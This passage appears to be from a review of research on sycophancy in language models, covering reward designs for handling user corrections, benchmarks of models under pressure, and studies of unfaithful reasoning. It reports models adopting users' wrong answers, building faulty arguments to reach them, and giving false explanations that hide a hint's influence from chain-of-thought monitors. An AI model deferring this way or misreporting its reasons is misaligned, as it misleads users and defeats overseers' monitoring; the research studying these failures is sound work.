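| Right | Right | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |

The reward weights favour keeping the first answer. Suppose the model thinks that answer is right with probability $p$, and that a change would fix any wrong answer. The expected reward is $0.6p - 0.1(1-p)$ for keeping the answer and $(1-p) - p$ for changing it. Changing has the higher expected reward only if $p$ is below about 0.41, whereas the threshold would be 0.5 if the model were simply rewarded for a right final answer.

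Xu and colleagues added the parts of their system one at a time and report changes as shares of all questions. For the 9B model, dividing those figures by the share of answers that were initially wrong or right gives approximate rates for each group.

| System | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| Reward for a right final answer | 7.1% | 8.3% |
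| Reward for the four outcomes | 13.9% | 7.3% |
| With tuned weights | 13.5% | 4.7% |
| With more weight on the second answer | 15.2% | 3.6% |
| With a finalising model | 25.4% | 9.8% |

Rewarding only the final answer made the model more likely to change wrong answers to right ones, but also right answers to wrong ones. Once tuned, the four-outcome reward tripled the corrections and reduced the losses of right answers. This is the best evidence so far that training can improve both in a reasoning model. The full system ends with a second model that reads the question and the candidate answers and picks one. Adding this model nearly tripled the loss of right answers. The full system's headline accuracy also reflects the second model's own ability to answer the questions. Since the feedback contained no arguments, the experiment doesn't show how the model would respond to a persuasive argument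 for a wrong answer.

Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, rewarded individual reasoning steps. Their method, SMART, explores several versions of each step, more of them where the model is unsure. A step earns reward for reducing uncertainty about the right answer $Y^*$:

$$r_t = H(Y^* \mid z_{t-1}) - H(Y^* \mid z_t)$$

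where $H$ is entropy and $z_t$ is the question and reasoning up to step $t$. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary model that the method teaches to reason about what users say. Without any misleading claim, its accuracy was 56.7%.

| Method | Accuracy when the user makes a wrong claim | Right suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.5% | – |
| Told to think step by step | 7.5% | 73.3% |
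| SFT on examples of disagreement | 21.6% | 46.7% |
| GRPO | 37.0% | 50.2% |
| SMART | 50.3% | 79.6% |

Many newer methods still train only against wrong suggestions. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) used GRPO to make five models less likely to adopt a wrong answer suggested by the user. The rate at which they did so fell by 15 to 17 points but remained between 53% and 64%. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) rewards the answer that the model's knowledge best supports, and acknowledges that this reward preserves the error if the model's belief is wrong.

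### Current models under pressure

The strongest current models rarely give in to an unfounded challenge. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a simulated student presents correct work on a problem in statics, the study of forces in structures at rest, and insists that it is wrong. Gemini 4 Argon confirmed the work in 98.5% of cases, GPT-6 Astra in 96.5%, Claude Fable 5.1 in 92.5% and Claude Opus 5 in 90.5%. Other commercial models did worse. On problems they had solved themselves, commercial models rejected the correct solution 12.4% of the time overall, ranging from 1.6% for Argon to 25.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

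Models are more easily misled by a student who gives an argument than by one who merely insists. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) presented wrong suggestions in three ways. Two of them lowered performance by 11% and 7% on average. The third backed the suggestion with a wrong solution written by another capable model, and performance fell by 34%. Some of the models that performed best without suggestions, including DeepSeek V3.2, were highly vulnerable to this third method.

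*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) compared how often models adopted suggestions from users and the same suggestions from sources described as trustworthy, such as an expert, a textbook or a tool. Every suggestion contradicted the model's first answer, and half were right. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the suggestions from users and 27% of those from trusted sources, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. A model that could perfectly tell right from wrong would have adopted half. Opus adopted far fewer, so it must have rejected many right corrections, even though it is much less sycophantic than Sonnet by the usual measure. Sonnet accepted nearly every wrong suggestion from a trusted source.

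### What longer reasoning does

*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) argues that models look worse under pressure when they have no room to think. Lee asked four small models multiple-choice questions, challenged every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and limited how much they could write before giving a final answer.

| Model and questions | Reply limit (tokens) | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Change in accuracy |
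|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 12.3% | 8.4% | −1.3 |
| | 1,024 | 43.2% | 13.6% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 21.8% | 13.0% | −2.6 |
| | 1,024 | 43.1% | 12.6% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, school science | 96 | 21.3% | 3.6% | −0.1 |
| | 1,024 | 49.6% | 3.6% | +3.9 |

Longer replies greatly increased corrections but mostly did not affect the loss of right answers. Lee uses the same arithmetic as above to derive a break-even rule for challenging every answer. If a model corrects a share $c$ of its wrong answers and loses a share $k$ of its right ones, the challenges help when first-try accuracy is below a limit of $c/(c+k)$. On the science questions, OLMo-2 7B had a first-try accuracy of 76.6%, above its limit of 74.2%, and the challenges lowered its accuracy by 1.2 points.

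However, the size of the effect depends a lot on the experiment's design. Lee switched off Qwen3's thinking mode and took the first answer from the model's token probabilities, before it had written any reasoning. The model therefore had its first chance to reason about the question when it replied to the challenge. Much of the "self-correction" may be the ordinary benefit of reasoning, which a model that had already thought for several minutes would not get again.

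Results for reasoning models are mixed. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, found that reasoning generally made final answers less sycophantic. In some cases, though, the models used faulty logic, calculation errors or one-sided arguments to reach the user's answer, which made giving in look like a reasoned conclusion. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested three models, with reasoning on and off, with users who stated a false belief. With reasoning on, the models were less likely to replace a right answer with an expression of uncertainty. But when they had been uncertain at first, they adopted the user's wrong answer more often, in up to 56.1% of cases for Qwen and 39.8% for Doubao.

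This suggests that reasoning helps when the model can derive the answer and may hurt when it has no firm basis for judging the user's claim. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) is consistent with this. It studied models that had given in to a user on questions about images. The experiment replaced their reasoning with the correct reasoning they had produced without pressure, kept the user's message and asked only for the answer. On mathematics problems, 79.2% of the wrong answers became right again. The effect was much smaller on medical images, where the models had misread the picture. The restored reasoning had probably already reached the answer, so the models may have copied some of the corrected answers from it.

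*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) found that when reasoning models of up to 8 billion parameters commit to a user's wrong suggestion, they do so gradually over the reasoning trace. It used the models' internal activity to detect, with 74–85% accuracy, the sentences where they committed. If the decision forms during the reasoning, intervening then could still change it.

### Influence that a model does not report

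Reading a model's reasoning or asking the model does not reliably show whether it accepted a hint for good reasons. Macar and colleagues had already collected reasoning traces that ended in a professor's wrong answer without mentioning the professor.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which almost always include Einstein. They inserted a sentence in the reasoning trace telling the model to leave Einstein out, giving either a mild reason (political propaganda had misused his name) or an absurd one (the model hates humans). Afterwards they asked the model why his name was missing.

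| Model | List includes the name: no hint | Mild hint | Absurd hint | Admits the reason: mild | Absurd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 43.6% | 26.4% | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 7.1% | 8.1% | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 13.9% | 7.8% | 14.2% | 1.0% |

Models typically gave a respectable reason, such as covering a range of scientific fields, instead of the real one. The low figures for DeepSeek-R1 may overstate this tendency. Hao and colleagues report asking the question after every run with a hint, including many in which R1 had still named the scientist and so had no omission to explain.

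In that experiment the hint stood in the trace for anyone to read, and only the later explanation was false. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, show that the trace itself can leave an influence out, even on problems the model can't solve without reasoning. They estimate the influence by comparing runs:

$$R = \frac{\max(0,\ p_1 - p_0)}{p_1}$$

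Here $p_1$ is how often the model gives a certain answer when the prompt contains some detail, and $p_0$ is how often it gives that answer without it. $R$ is the minimum share of those answers that the detail affected. On a hard medical task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct diagnoses that needed reasoning, and this was almost never stated in the traces.

The same calculation applies to feedback. If a model answers 67 to the baker's problem in 5% of runs, and in 25% after a user suggests 67, then the suggestion accounts for at least 80% of the 67s given after it, regardless of the reasoning in the traces. A single trace can't show whether the model checked a correction or merely deferred to it.

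### Whether the two goals conflict

Shapira and colleagues argue that a model gives in to a user and learns from good evidence through the same process, by moving towards whatever its context asserts. If so, a model that accepts more right corrections should also accept more wrong ones, and any treatment for sycophancy should also make the model slower to learn from its context.

Much of the evidence suggests that sycophancy and updating from reliable sources are linked. Prompts that warned models against deferring to users reduced both their deference and their adoption of suggestions from trusted sources, and the two drops were closely correlated (0.87 for the commercial models). In two small open models, researchers identified 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy and set them to zero. The models then gave in less to users, but they also accepted fewer right corrections from reliable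 sources, while their general abilities hardly changed. A separate search for the weights behind updating from reliable sources found about a third of the same 1,000. By comparison, repeating the sycophancy search with different examples gave an overlap of 70–85%, so the two processes share some but not all of their mechanism.

The rival view is that checking alone explains why a model accepts right corrections and rejects wrong ones. If so, anything that improves checking should widen the gap between $a$ and $b$, and the gap should stay small where the model has no means to check. Lee's results support this view. With short replies, the internal signals that predicted which wrong answers a model would correct also predicted which right ones it would abandon, but this link disappeared with full replies. The results of balanced training also fit this view. It produced a gap of 56 points on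 the safety questions, which the model mostly got right unaided, but only 16 points on the knowledge questions, which it mostly got wrong.

Both views can be right about different interventions. A warning in the prompt, a deleted weight or training on resistance alone changes how much the model trusts its context, so $a$ and $b$ move together. ReCrit's four-outcome reward and SMART's rewards for useful steps encourage the model to distinguish good corrections from bad ones. Shapira and colleagues themselves expect separating the two to require targeted training. The dispute is more serious for feedback that nobody can check during the conversation, because the model's response then depends only on how much it trusts its context.

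*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that an agent write down its claims, evidence and confidence in each claim before it reads the user's reply, which makes the checking easier to see. The agent can then compare the user's objection with a record that the objection has not influenced.

### Requests and claims of fact

How much weight a model should give a message depends on the kind of message. If the user in the baker's problem writes "give me the answer in dozens", the model has nothing to verify and should comply without arguing. With claims of fact, as with the updates in prompt guidance, the model should normally take the user's word for a new sales figure but check a multiplication itself.

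Other claims fall in between, since the model can't derive them and the user may or may not know. Bayes' rule says what an ideal reasoner would do. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the model is 90% sure of its own, and a source that is right 80% of the time disagrees. If the source's mistakes are independent of the model's, the odds in favour of the model's answer fall from 9 to

$$9 \times \frac{0.2}{0.8} = 2.25$$

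and the model should keep it. If the source is right 95% of the time, the odds fall to about 0.47 and it should switch. By this standard, the model may be right to accept a correction that turns out to be false.

In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, models adopted a wrong answer more often as the stated accuracy of its source rose, and when a user and a reliable source disagreed, they usually followed the source. Telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer made little difference, so adapting answers to please the reader doesn't explain much of the deference. But most models accepted an answer almost as readily when a user said it came from a lookup tool as when the tool itself returned it. Any user can make that claim, so the software would have to confirm the source, as it would for prompt guidance.

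Where a message appears affects how a model classifies it. When Hao and colleagues put a hint to leave out Lincoln in the user's prompt, the model treated it as a user request that it was entitled to grant. In the trace, the same hint became "I should avoid Lincoln", the model's own judgement. A correction written into the trace therefore loses the information the model would need to determine whether to obey or check it.

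Training data seldom makes the distinction either. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) comes close. Its test questions set a user's unsupported opinion against a supplied document, and it counts the document's answer as correct even though the document is deliberately counterfactual. That is fair if the user wants answers based on the document, but wrong if the user wants the truth. ReCrit's reward can make the opposite mistake. If a user changed the question between the two answers, a model that complied would appear to have abandoned a right answer and would lose a point.

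A message can also contain both a request and a claim. A user who insists that 17 × 6 is 112 may just want to know what follows from that figure. The model can answer that 67 rolls would be left if the figure were 112, and add that 17 × 6 is 102.
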